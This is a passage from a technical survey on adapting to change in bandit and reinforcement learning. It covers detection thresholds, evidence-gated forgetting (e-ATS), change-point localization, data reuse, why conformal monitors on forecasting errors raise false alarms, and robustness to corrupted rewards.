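Gerogiannis and colleagues give 1.24 billion rounds as the minimum for detection, based on Test 1. By the same reasoning, Test 2 could in principle raise an alarm after about 80 million rounds. Both figures are best cases. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, the minimum for two arms is 143 billion rounds, which a site with 1,000 visitors per second would take four and a half years to reach. MASTER's regret bound is also larger than the total available reward until a run exceeds about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds, so it guarantees nothing before then. In reinforcement learning, according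 to the *DARLING* paper, MASTER can need an unrealistic number of episodes to detect a change, even in favourable cases.

Simulations were consistent with the arithmetic. In runs of 100,000 rounds with five arms, MASTER never declared a change, whether the environment changed ten times or more than 3,000 times. Its regret was close to that of a learner that restarted with 5% probability in each round.

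#### The reported error in the proof

Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in Wei and Luo's regret proof. MASTER decides which copies to schedule by independent random draws at the start of a block. One step of the proof assumes that the block is still running at round $t$, but uses the original probability that a copy starts at that round. They argue that this is wrong because the draws influence when a block ends. They doubt that the error is easy to repair and believe it could invalidate the regret bound.

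This part of the objection isn't conclusive. Whether a block survives until round $t$ depends on the copies that started earlier, and the draw for a copy due to start at $t$ is independent of those. But the same step uses a condition on the estimate at round $t$ itself, which may depend on whether the new copy has started. The proof may therefore need repair, but the published argument doesn't show that the theorem is false.

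All three critics also wrote the papers on DAL and its predecessor for multi-armed bandits, so they have a stake in the matter. That doesn't affect the calculation of MASTER's thresholds, which anyone can check, but it is a reason for caution about the simulations, because they designed both the tests and one of the competing methods. Their objection about run length also applies to their own theorem, whose conditions can't hold for two offers in runs of fewer than billions of rounds. The practical difference is that DAL's detectors can raise alarms in short runs, and they did so in the experiments.

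## Should a learner need evidence of change before it adapts, and how much should it relearn?

Scheduled forgetting and full restarts both discard data that may still be correct. A compromise is to keep one estimate based on the full history and another that forgets old data, and to use the second only once there is evidence of change. Gulati, Wang and Au (2026), in *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, built such a learner, called e-process-authorized Thompson sampling (e-ATS), and tested whether waiting for evidence improves its results.

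### Two memories and a permission

For each arm, e-ATS keeps two Beta curves of the kind Thompson sampling uses. One includes every reward from the arm. The other is a short memory whose counts shrink by 0.5% each round, so it covers roughly the last 200 rounds.

At first e-ATS uses only the full histories. It plays optimistic Thompson sampling (OTS), which scores each arm by the higher of its random draw and the mean of its curve. OTS is the "anchor" of the title, the stationary policy that the learner should not leave without good reason.

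The evidence comes from bets against the hypothesis that an arm's rate never changes. As explained earlier, no single bet can make money against this hypothesis if the rate could be anything. e-ATS avoids this problem by also assuming that each arm's constant rate was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The hypothesis then gives a definite probability for each reward. After $S$ successes in $n$ trials, the next trial succeeds with probability $(S+1)/(n+2)$.

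A gambler assigned to a candidate change-point uses the same formula but counts only the rewards since that point. Suppose an arm has 56 successes in its first 93 trials, and the candidate is trial 94. Under the hypothesis, the next trial succeeds with probability 57/95, or 60%, while the gambler, who has no data yet, uses 50%. A success multiplies the gambler's money by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the bet is fair if the true probability is 60%. If only two of the next ten trials succeed, the gambler's probability falls to 25%, while the probability under the hypothesis falls only to 56%. Another failure would then multiply the money by 1.71.

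The candidates are trials 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and so on, each about 25% later than the one before. An arm with 1,000 rewards therefore needs only 26 gamblers. Gambler $j$ starts with $1/(j(j+1))$ of one unit, and the evidence $E_k$ for arm $k$ is the total wealth of its gamblers, including money they have not yet bet.

Once $E_k$ reaches $K/\alpha$, where $K$ is the number of arms, e-ATS is permanently allowed to use arm $k$'s short memory. With four arms and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the threshold is 80. The short memory's influence then depends on a relevance score between 0 and 1, which measures how far the arm's recent rewards have differed from what its full history predicted. If the rewards match the prediction again, the relevance falls and so does the short memory's influence. The short memory's weight in the arm's score is roughly the relevance raised to the power 0.3, so even a relevance of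 0.1 gives it about half the weight.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the hypothesis is true, the probability that e-ATS ever picks a different arm from OTS is at most $\alpha$.

The first limits false permissions. Each gambler's bets are fair, so an arm's total evidence is a martingale that starts at one. This holds whatever rule the learner uses to pick arms, as with other betting tests. By Ville's inequality, the evidence for any one arm reaches $K/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha/K$. By a union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the $K$ arms is at most $\alpha$.

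The second part compares e-ATS and OTS when both use the same random draws and each arm would give both the same sequence of rewards. Until some arm has permission, every short memory has zero weight, so the two policies compute the same scores, pick the same arms and see the same rewards.

The limit applies to the average over the random rates that the hypothesis assumes, so the chance of a false permission could be higher for a particular set of rates. An average of 5% would still allow a 50% chance for a tenth of all possible sets of rates. False permissions were rare when Gulati and colleagues drew the rates at random as assumed. At most 4 of 4,000 runs in any of three settings had one. The detector by Saha and Ramdas that bets against every constant rate separately limits false alarms for each rate.

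The theorem also doesn't cover how well e-ATS performs after it departs from OTS. While the environment stays the same, the theorem implies only that the two policies' expected regret per round differs by at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, e-ATS could lose 0.05 more per round than OTS, which is more than four times what OTS lost in the stationary tests described below.

### How many observations permission takes

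Suppose candidate $j$ splits an arm's history into $n_0$ earlier rewards with average $\hat p_0$ and $n_1$ later ones with average $\hat p_1$, and let $\hat p$ be the overall average. Gulati and colleagues proved that

$$\ln E_k\ge I-\ln\big((n_0+1)(n_1+1)\big)-\ln\big(j(j+1)\big),$$

$$I=n_0\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_0,\hat p)+n_1\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_1,\hat p),$$

where kl is the same measure of misfit as in the GLR test. The two penalties arise because the gambler doesn't know the rates or the change-point.

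Take an arm with 93 rewards that average 60%, followed by rewards that average 20%. The 16th candidate is trial 94, exactly where the change happens. After 140 further trials the overall average is 36%, and

$$I = 93\times0.119+140\times0.0607\approx19.55.$$

The penalties are ln(94 × 141) = 9.49 and ln(16 × 17) = 5.61, which leaves 4.45. This exceeds the ln 80 = 4.38 required with four arms and $\alpha$ = 0.05, so about 140 further trials are enough.

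The bound is conservative. When computed exactly for the same averages, the evidence passes 80 after about 56 trials. A gambler who knew both rates and when the change happened would need about 13 trials.

The learner waits longer for permission to adapt when the change falls between two candidates. Suppose the site has two offers, and A's rate falls from 60% to 30% after 1,000 showings. The last candidate before the fall is showing 888, so the gambler's data include 113 old responses that dilute the new ones. Ignoring chance variation, permission comes about 160 showings after the fall, compared with about 80 for the full GLR test and 500 for A's plain average.

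An arm with a short history may never provide enough evidence of a change. If its rate falls from 60% to 20% after 23 rewards, the matching candidate's evidence settles below the threshold of 80, no matter how many more rewards arrive. If the fall comes after 29 rewards, the evidence settles above the threshold.

### Results on two test suites

To measure the effect of the permission step, Gulati and colleagues compared e-ATS with an "open ramp", the same learner without that step. The open ramp uses an arm's short memory as soon as its relevance is above zero. They also replaced the e-process with two GLR rules and left everything else unchanged.

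They fixed the design of the first suite, and the margin that would count as success, before they ran it. It had 16,380 changing environments of nine kinds, with 4 to 64 arms. The second suite had 4,500 runs on nine kinds of environment from earlier research, with 4 or 32 arms. The table shows the average dynamic regret per round:

| Policy | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| OTS (full history only) | 0.0494 | 0.2157 |
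| Open ramp (no permission needed) | 0.0540 | 0.1414 |
| e-ATS | 0.0390 | 0.1530 |
| Certified GLR rule | 0.0418 | 0.1750 |
| Practical GLR rule | 0.0392 | 0.1529 |

e-ATS had 27.7% lower regret than the open ramp on the first suite and 8.2% higher regret on the second. It beat OTS on both.

e-ATS showed its clearest benefit when the environment did not change. In 1,820 stationary environments, it gave permission to only one arm in total, and its regret matched that of OTS at 0.0116 per round, compared with 0.0294 for the open ramp. The open ramp was a very hasty alternative, though, because by Gulati and colleagues' formulas, a single reward gives its short memory about 70% of the weight when there are four arms.

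#### Why the result reversed

The number of arms explains part of the difference between the suites. On the first suite, the open ramp did slightly better with four arms, while e-ATS did better with eight or more, and its lead grew as the number of arms increased to 64. But on the second suite, the open ramp did better even with 32 arms, so the number of arms can't be the only cause.

Frequent change is a likely reason for the reversal. In one type of environment in the second suite, each of four arms changes about once every 50 rounds. An arm may get only a dozen trials in that time, far too few to earn permission. By the end of the runs, 38% of arms had permission on the second suite, compared with 10% on the first. However, the first suite also included rapidly switching environments, and e-ATS had the lower average regret there too. Gulati and colleagues say they can't tell from their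 comparison whether the reversal comes from late adaptation, the short memory itself or the choices that follow.

A third possible cause is exploration. e-ATS has no forced exploration, so it collects no evidence about an arm it has stopped showing. Suppose B has 500 showings at 50% and A's rate is 60%. A draw from B's full-history curve exceeds 60% only a few times in a million, so B could improve without e-ATS detecting it. Under the open ramp, B's short-memory curve flattens while B goes untried, and an occasional high draw causes B to be shown again. These extra trials are useful if neglected arms often improve. Otherwise they reduce reward, probably by more when there are many arms.

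#### The near-tie with a simpler test

The practical GLR rule uses the unproven threshold that Besson and colleagues recommended. Its regret was 0.4% higher than e-ATS's on the first suite and 0.04% lower on the second, so the advantage of the e-process is its guarantee rather than lower regret. Similar regret is expected because the two rules require nearly the same amount of evidence. In the example with 93 earlier rewards, both allow the learner to adapt after about 56 further trials.

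The certified GLR rule limits false permissions for every fixed set of rates. This guarantee is stronger, but the rule had 7% more regret than e-ATS on the first suite and 14% more on the second.

Gulati and colleagues also compared e-ATS with 16 established methods on the second suite, using their own implementations. e-ATS had an average rank of 9.7 out of 17. Sliding-window UCB had the lowest regret, 0.0999, and GLR-klUCB had the best average rank and a regret of 0.1048. Both had about a third less regret than e-ATS. With 32 arms e-ATS did better, and it ranked first in environments where some arms were stable while others drifted or switched.

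Requiring evidence of change makes most sense when the environment is likely to stay stable for long periods and needless adaptation would hurt performance. If the environment changes constantly, waiting for evidence may do more harm than forgetting too much.

### Resetting all arms or only some

e-ATS never erases anything, and an arm that has permission can't be tested again. Gulati and colleagues name a permission that can restart as future work. Most other methods respond to an alarm by discarding data, and they differ in how much.

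Besson and colleagues describe M-UCB, which discards the history of every arm, and CUSUM-UCB, which discards only that of the arm that changed. They also describe Exp3.R, which resets all arms, but only when it detects that an inferior arm has become the best.

The choice between restarting every arm and resetting only one matters more when there are many arms. Suppose a site has 20 offers and shows each to 250 visitors after a full restart. If 19 of them have click rates 10 percentage points below the best, the restart loses 475 clicks, while relearning a single inferior offer loses 25. But if all 20 rates change at once, a site that resets only the offer that triggered an alarm keeps using the other 19 outdated histories until each of those offers triggers its own.

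*Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Causally Related Rewards* (2023) describes a compromise in which the learner sorts the arms into groups and resets a whole group when it detects a change in one member. This suits settings such as social networks, where people form clusters. The groups must be correct, because if a change affects several groups, the learner keeps outdated data for any group in which it has not yet detected the change.

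### Locating the change

If the learner can tell when the change happened, the observations between the change and the alarm are worth keeping, even for the arm that changed.

CUSUM gives a single estimate of the change-point. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that gives a set of possible change-points with a stated level of confidence, without requiring knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. Both this method and their earlier one, from *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), work with any detector, but the earlier one required the user to specify separate classes of distributions for before and after the change.

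The new method tests every possible change-point $t$ up to the alarm with two bets on ranks, like those of a conformal test martingale:

- The forward bet starts at $t$ and runs to the alarm. If the change came at $t$, all these observations follow the new distribution and are exchangeable. If it came later, they mix old and new data, and the gambler tends to win.
- The backward bet starts just before $t$ and runs back to the first observation. The gambler tends to win if the change came earlier than $t$.

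The method rules out $t$ if either gambler's wealth exceeds $1/(\alpha r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the probability that the detector would have raised no alarm before $t$ if nothing had changed. The threshold depends on $r_t$ because the guarantee covers only runs in which the alarm came after the change. This selects for runs without an earlier alarm, so the threshold must be higher when few runs last until $t$. If the detector uses only ranks, the site can estimate $r_t$ by running it on random numbers, because ranks behave the same way whatever the data's distribution, as long as it doesn't change.

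With $\alpha$ = 0.05 for each bet, the remaining set contains the true change-point with probability at least 90%, given that the alarm was not false. The observations before the change must be exchangeable with one another, and so must those after it.

In one test, the images switched from the handwritten digit 3 to the digit 7 at observation 400. The 90% set ran from 395 to 400, so a learner could have kept everything from observation 400 onwards. In a harder version, the share of 7s rose from 20% to 80%, and the set ran from 396 to 407. Saha and Ramdas also repeated the earlier wine test with 399 white wines followed by red ones. The forward bet alone was enough to certify the first 386 wines as white with 90% confidence, so a winery would know which bottles it could safely release.

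Keeping the responses collected since the change would modestly reduce how much the site has to relearn. If A's rate falls from 60% to 30% and a GLR test raises an alarm 80 showings later, those 80 responses could replace up to a third of the 250 showings that A gets after a restart. But a click carries much less information than an image of a digit, so the set of possible change-points would probably be wider, and the site could keep only some of the 80 responses.

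### Keeping the parts of a model that still hold

Reusing the data that a change did not affect can avoid more relearning in reinforcement learning, where the learner estimates a reward and a set of transition probabilities for every combination of state and action. A single change may affect only a few of these combinations. If someone blocks one aisle of a warehouse, a robot's data on the other aisles are still valid.

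*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) describes a learner that chooses how much past data to use for each estimate separately. The environment changes only between periods of known length. For each estimate, the learner starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, most recent first. It computes a confidence interval after each addition and stops when no single value lies in all the intervals so far.

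The procedure might work like this for offer A. In the current period, 30 of 100 visitors clicked, which gives an interval of 20% to 40%. In the previous period, 180 of 300 clicked. Combining both periods gives an average of 52.5% and an interval half as wide, from 47.5% to 57.5%. This interval doesn't overlap the current period's, so the site uses only the current data for A. If B's intervals overlap, the site keeps B's older data.

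A change too small to separate the intervals may go undetected, but the estimate must still lie within the interval from the data collected since that change, which limits the error. The guarantee therefore does not require changes to be of a minimum size.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of entries that can change between periods, and $H$ the number of observations per period. The learner needs data from only about the last $1/\varepsilon$ periods. For example, if 2% of entries can change, it keeps summaries of 50 periods. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the learner's long-run average loss is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/H}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

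Maity and colleagues ran simulations with 50 states and four actions. They compared their method with learners that restart in every period, use the full history, or use a shared window, which applies the shortest history chosen for any estimate to all of them. Their method had the lowest average loss by the end. Over the last 40 periods, its loss was 28.2% lower than the shared window's when four rewards and four sets of transition probabilities changed at a time, and 65.2% lower when one of each changed. The gain was larger with fewer changes because a shared window discards good data for the other estimates whenever one estimate needs a short history. The full-history learner's loss grew as outdated data accumulated.

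The method avoids several of the hardest problems in this report. The learner is given the times when changes can occur and the share of entries they can affect. It also receives random samples of every state and action, whatever policy it follows, so it still gets data on actions its policy avoids. The results show how much selective reuse helps when the learner has suitable data, but not whether a learner that must explore for itself could gain as much.

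### When old conditions return

Suppose A's click rate switches back and forth between 60% and 30%. A learner that discards its data after every switch keeps relearning the same two rates.

In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) measured how much a learner can gain by reusing past data. Their learner predicts the mean of each new observation, and its regret is the total error of those predictions. With $S$ changes in $T$ rounds, a learner that starts afresh after each change has regret of order $\sqrt{ST}$, even if it knows when the changes occur. If the mean takes only $M$ values, a learner that also knows which rounds share the same mean can pool their data and reduce its regret to order $\sqrt{MT}$. For 100 changes between two values, that is about a sevenfold reduction.

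In practice, the learner has to detect the changes and recognize the values from noisy data. A method called Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR) splits past data into blocks at each alarm. It compares the average of the current block with that of each stored block and pools their data if the difference could be due to chance. To keep this selection from biasing the predictions, ECR uses odd-numbered observations for detection and matching and even-numbered ones for estimation.

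Stored blocks rarely contain data from only one regime. Because alarms come late, a block can end with data from the next regime. It can also contain a short regime that the detector missed. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026), by the same three researchers, points out that missed changes also distort the data the detector uses to judge later changes, so one miss can make the next more likely.

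A small error in a block does little harm once, but the harm adds up if the learner reuses the block thousands of times. ECR therefore limits how much it reuses each block. Each time it uses a block in an average of $W$ observations, it adds $1/W$ to that block's total, and it stops using the block when the total reaches a limit, which is 4 in the main theorem. A block used only in averages of 1,000 observations lasts for 4,000 rounds. Newer blocks from the same regime then replace it. Gafni and colleagues constructed a case in which ECR without this limit has regret of at least order $T^{5/8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

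With the budget, ECR's regret is of order $\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithmic factors, if there are at most about $\sqrt{T}$ changes. No method can achieve this rate when changes are much more frequent, because some delay in detecting each change is unavoidable.

In simulations with four recurring values, regret grew as $T^{0.54}$ for ECR, $T^{0.49}$ for a learner with perfect information and $T^{0.73}$ for one that never reused data. More reuse always helped when the stored blocks were clean. When the blocks contained data from missed regimes, regret first fell and then rose as the reuse budget grew, and the best budget was smaller for more contaminated blocks.

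Gafni and colleagues also tested ECR on recordings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of the chemical diacetyl. They shuffled the order of the concentrations within each of 21 days, which gave 63 segments. ECR had lower regret than a learner that restarted after each alarm, a moving average that discounted old data, and a method that combined models from earlier segments without first checking that they matched.

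ECR receives every observation, whatever it predicts. A bandit learner receives rewards only from the arms it chooses, so if it reused contaminated data, it could wrongly stop choosing an arm and never collect the rewards that would correct the mistake. Gafni and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

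## Do the false-alarm guarantees hold on real data?

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only while the data satisfy the null hypothesis, and ordinary data often violate that hypothesis even when nothing harmful has happened. Suppose offer A draws clicks from 56% of visitors on weekdays and 70% at weekends, every week. The average is 60%, and the site has no reason to change anything. Yet a gambler who makes the best bet against a constant rate of 60% reaches 20 units after about 140 visitors on a Saturday, or about 900 on a Monday. A conformal test martingale has the same problem, because clicks cluster at weekends in a way that a random ordering of the visitors would almost never produce.

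Developers often demonstrate these monitors on data that satisfy the null. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a tutorial for a Python library, runs two monitors on 1,680 artificial cases from a single distribution. Neither raised an alarm on these cases, and when the distribution shifted mildly, both detected the change within about 410 cases. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes another such package, claims false-alarm control only for exchangeable data. These demonstrations show that the code works, but not how a monitor behaves on a time series.

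### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a conformal monitor inside a forecasting system, after fixing the design and success criteria. Three frozen pretrained models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) each predicted the next 96 steps of a series. A small Kalman filter corrected their forecasts with a slope and an intercept for each step ahead, which it updated as the true values arrived.

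The monitor watched the errors of the corrected forecasts. At each step $t$ it computed

$$s_t=\sum_{h=1}^{96}\frac{e_{t,h}^2}{S_{t,h}},$$

where $e_{t,h}$ is the error $h$ steps ahead and $S_{t,h}$ is the variance the filter expected for it. The monitor ranked this score against the last 250 scores, bet on unusually high ones and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, the usual threshold for a 5% limit. Each alarm started a 50-step recovery period meant to speed up learning. The filter quadrupled its uncertainty about its slopes and intercepts (a "soft reset") and temporarily assumed that they were changing up to ten times as fast. Outside recovery periods, a separate check clipped or skipped extreme errors.

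The tests used five public data series: two of transformer temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and traffic. Each had between 12,922 and 52,117 test steps. Combining these with three versions of the monitor, three forecasting models and three random seeds gave 135 runs, and every run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about 7 runs should have raised an alarm under the 5% limit. The same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent artificial scores, so a coding error did not cause the alarms on real data.

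Nobody had corrupted the "clean" real series, but they may contain genuine changes, so the alarm counts alone don't prove that the alarms were false. For stronger evidence, Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial series with a fixed pattern and independent noise as a second control. It raised 33 to 42 alarms in each of 60 runs.

The alarms also made the filter's errors worse in the weather series, where a short period of large errors ended in an extreme one at step 18,536. With TimesFM 2.5, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps during this period, so the filter stayed in recovery, learning at its fastest rate from its worst data with the check for extreme errors switched off. Its squared error at step 18,536 reached 115,500, compared with 9,800 without the monitor. With the other two models, the error passed the study's safety limit in all six runs.

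The soft reset alone reproduced those six failures. They also depended on the filter receiving all 96 future values at once, which is unrealistic. When the values arrived 96 steps late, no uncorrupted run failed, but the monitor still raised all three models' error on the weather series. The monitor also slowed adaptation to sudden changes in artificial series, which took the filter 128 to 155 steps with the monitor and 95 to 128 without it.

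### Why the scores were not exchangeable

A follow-up study, Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, separated three causes.

#### Overlapping labels

The label of a forecast is the set of 96 true values that it tried to predict. Two successive forecasts share 95 of those values, so a single surprising value raises 96 scores in a row. To isolate this effect, the researchers created artificial labels and scored them with the true forecast and the true noise variance, so that nothing had to be learned. In one version every forecast received fresh noise. In the other, successive labels shared their noise, as they do in a real series. Each score is then a moving sum of $m$ = 96 terms, and the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart is

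$$\frac{m-k}{m}\qquad\text{for } k<m,$$

or 99% for neighbours. One small p-value therefore tends to follow another, and the gambler's gains compound.

The monitor followed the textbook method, ranking each score against all earlier ones and never resetting its wealth. The underlying process stayed the same throughout. In 60 runs of 20,000 steps for each kind of noise, the monitor's wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 runs with fresh noise and 58 or 59 with shared noise, depending on how it broke ties. The difference was similar with heavier-tailed noise and with forecasts of 24 or 192 steps.

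#### A scale estimate that is still converging

The artificial series in the earlier study had independent noise, so overlap doesn't explain the alarms there. Han and colleagues reran that test in 22 variants, switching parts of the system off or changing how it started. All eleven variants that learned the noise variance during monitoring, after the standard 500-step warm-up, raised alarms in all 60 runs. The eight that held it fixed raised alarms in 1 to 3 of 60 runs.

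The filter's estimate of the variance started slightly too high and then fell towards the true value. Since the score divides by this estimate, the average score rose from about 90 to 96. New scores therefore tended to exceed old ones, and the gambler profited from this trend. The fixed estimate was three times too high, but this error was constant, so it didn't affect the ranks of the scores, which are all the test uses. Extending the warm-up to 2,000 steps removed every alarm.

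On the real series, however, holding the variance fixed made no difference, and all 45 runs still raised alarms.

#### Dependence in the forecast errors

Forecast errors persist, so a model that predicts too low a temperature for noon will probably do the same for one o'clock. In the real series, the typical correlation between successive errors was 0.72 to 0.98. When Han and colleagues scored the frozen models' own errors, with no filter, the textbook monitor raised an alarm in 45 of 45 runs. It still did so in 39 of 45 when they rescaled the errors by their recent size. A system can therefore violate the null even if it doesn't adapt.

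Overlapping forecasts made this dependence worse. When the researchers scored one randomly chosen step of each forecast, neighbouring scores rarely shared a true value, and the monitor raised an alarm in 181 of 270 replays. When they chose the steps so that 96 scores in a row shared the same true value, it raised an alarm in all 90 replays. Shuffling the errors across a whole run cut the alarms to 5 of 45 runs with immediate feedback and 8 of 45 with late feedback, but shuffling also scatters any real change.

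The original monitor still raised an alarm in at least 87 of 90 runs when the threshold was raised from 20 to 100 million. The quality of the filter did not explain the result either. ORCA, a better correction method, improved the forecasts for every series except weather, even with late feedback, but its scores still triggered an alarm in all 45 runs.

Other detectors failed on the same scores. E-detectors with thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000 raised alarms in all 405 replays. WATCH, which reweights old data to match new inputs, raised alarms in all 180 of its replays, 141 of them before the reweighting could begin. Once the reweighting began, the inputs in three of the series had changed so much that the weighted reference data carried little more information than a single observation. Han and colleagues chose the input features for this replay themselves, so other settings might do better.

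### How adaptation hides a lasting change

A monitor that watches an adapting model can also miss a real change. Han and colleagues added a constant to every label after the first 60% of each test series. On the four series other than weather, the filter's scores rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times their earlier level for the first 96 steps after the shift. Over the next 96 steps, they were near or well below the earlier level because the filter had learned the shift. The frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level for at least 2,000 steps.

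An e-detector with a threshold of 400 that used every 96th score detected the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it was applied to the frozen models' errors. It raised no alarm at the same point in the unshifted series. It detected the shift in none of the 45 runs when it was applied to the filter's errors.

A hidden change is harmless if the model has adapted correctly. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares the current risk of the adapted models with the original model's risk before deployment, so a change that the models have fully adapted to does not warrant an alarm. But a filter that has learned to match wrong labels also produces small errors. The frozen model's errors show that something has changed, but not whether it was the world or the labels.

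The right response depends on which it is. In a live test, each alarm from the frozen model's errors paused the filter's learning for 480 steps. During the pause, the system used either the paused filter's forecasts or the frozen model's. The table shows the median error relative to a filter that ignored the alarms:

| Forecasts during the pause | Wrong labels, immediate feedback | Wrong labels, late feedback | Real change, immediate feedback | Real change, late feedback |
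|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused filter | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Frozen model | 0.67 | 0.70 | 6.66 | 1.99 |

Switching to the frozen model cut the error by about a third when the labels were wrong, but increased it by a factor of about two or more when the change was real.

### Remedies and their limits

Scores 96 steps apart share no labels. Han and colleagues proved that using only scores spaced this far apart restores the 5% false-alarm limit in their artificial test, where the scorer knows the truth. The proof doesn't cover a scorer that learns, or real errors that stay correlated beyond 96 steps. In replays of the real scores with immediate feedback, the wealth reached 20 in 63% of sequences of consecutive scores but in only 3% of equally long sequences of spaced scores.

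In live use, reading only every 96th score cut the number of runs with an alarm from all 45 to 11. Much of that drop came from having fewer scores to test, since alarms per thousand scores fell only from 3.5 to 2.0. Reading fewer scores also made the monitor very slow to detect a lasting shift, with a median delay between 640 and 8,437 steps, depending on the setting.

Han and Qu recommend null-calibration runs, in which developers test the deployed system on data without a change and publish the number of alarms. The choice of data matters, because their monitor passed this test on independent scores but failed it on scores produced by the filter. The number of runs also matters, because one alarm in 60 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 7.7%.

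*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns against calibrating a test on shuffled observations when the data are dependent, because shuffling destroys correlation that the null hypothesis allows. It suggests resampling whole blocks or adjusting for the long-run variance, which includes the correlation between observations. Both methods can fail when the record is short. Han and colleagues calibrated a CUSUM test on 6,000 steps. On independent data, it raised false alarms in 34% of runs with blocks of 96 steps and in 62% with blocks of 500. The best variance adjustment lowered the rate to 11%. On the real scores, that version still raised an alarm in 144 of 180 runs, though some of those alarms may reflect genuine changes.

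Saha and Ramdas extended their e-detector to null hypotheses in which each observation may depend on the one before, and kept the same limits on false alarms. This helps only if the dependence has that form, so it doesn't cover correlation across 96 steps.

A site with a weekly cycle can more simply bet against the claim that, whatever has happened so far, A's click rate is at least 50%. That claim holds every day of the week until A falls below B. This approach is less useful with overlapping labels, because the next 95 scores after a large error are predictably high.

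If false alarms are unavoidable, the response to an alarm must not be able to do much damage. Across 450 runs with immediate feedback, most of them with corrupted labels, the original response led to 60 failures, compared with one when the soft reset was removed.

Han and colleagues also tried a blend of the filter's and the frozen model's forecasts, weighted by past accuracy, which needs no alarm. With late feedback, the filter did worse than the frozen model for every model and series, typically by 60%. The blend's median error was within 0.3% of the frozen model's, and in the worst case its error was 17.7% higher. After a real change, the blend did about as well as the filter on every series except weather. But its weights depend on the labels it receives, so it offers little protection against labels that stay wrong for a long time.

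### Do these results apply to bandits?

Neither study tested a bandit learner, whose choices determine which rewards it observes. A forecaster observes every true value regardless of what it predicted, and its predictions don't affect the weather.

Overlap should be less of a problem here, since each visitor's click is a separate observation. Observations do overlap if the site monitors a moving average, or an outcome such as spending over the next 30 days, where one holiday affects the totals for a whole month's customers.

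The nearest evidence is in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026), where two agents learned to cooperate over 40,000 episodes and the task changed halfway through. A test that compared recent and earlier values of an eight-episode moving average of the rewards raised about 300 alarms before the change. The same test on the unsmoothed rewards raised almost none, so the smoothing, which makes neighbouring values overlap, probably caused most of the false alarms. However, the unsmoothed version missed the change in four of six runs. The paper's own method, which tests how much the moving average fluctuates, raised about 10 alarms before the change and detected the change roughly 250 episodes after it happened.

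A bandit's progress can also look like a change, much as the converging variance did. Suppose offer A draws clicks from 60% of visitors and offer B from 10%. If a site starts by showing each offer to half its visitors, 35% of them click, and this rises towards 60% as the site settles on A. A monitor of the overall click rate would detect a change although neither offer has changed.

Responding to a false alarm can trigger more alarms. If the site restarts and shows each offer to 250 visitors, the overall rate drops back to 35%. A CUSUM test for a fall from 60% to 30%, with a threshold of 9.2, would then raise its next alarm after about 76 visitors, well before the site has finished exploring with 500, so the site would keep restarting and never settle on A.

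Testing each arm separately, as DAL does, avoids this loop because bets on a single arm stay fair however the learner chooses. But this assumes the learner's choices don't change the arm's rewards, which may be false if, for example, visitors respond less to an offer they have seen too often.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020) calls a bandit "rested" when the learner's own actions change the rewards and "restless" when the rewards change independently of those actions. When visitors to a site tire of an offer, an alarm is correct, but the site's own policy caused the change, and a restart will not stop visitors from tiring of the next offer too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws the same distinction for predictive models, between shifts caused by a model's deployment and shifts from outside. According to *Identifying Predictions That Influence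 the Future* (2024), ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish the two. The paper proposes a detector specifically for changes caused by a model's own predictions and tests it on real datasets with such changes added artificially.

### Corrupted rewards and provoked alarms

Some violations of the null are deliberate, as in click fraud and fake reviews. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced a bandit model of such problems, in which rewards come from fixed distributions but an adversary can alter them. The total corruption $C$ is the largest alteration in each round, summed over all rounds. Their algorithm does not need to know $C$. Its guarantee is nearly the best possible when $C$ is zero and worsens in proportion to $C$.

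*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) uses a similar model in which the adversary alters the expected rewards. By its measure, making A's click rate look like 30% instead of 60% for 1,000 visitors counts as 300 units of corruption. A real fall over the same period would produce identical data. Because a learner built for corruption should keep A while one built for change should drop it, the site must decide in advance which explanation is more plausible.

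Sequential tests can also allow for some corrupt data. *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) constructs confidence intervals for a mean. These intervals stay valid at every moment if at most a known fraction of the data is corrupt. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) constructs betting tests that tolerate the same kind of corruption, even if an adversary chooses it in response to earlier observations.

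This protection makes detection slower. If an adversary can move A's apparent click rate by up to 5 percentage points, the null hypothesis must include every rate from 55% to 65%. The test then cannot detect a fall to 55%, and it takes about 44% longer to detect a fall to 30%.

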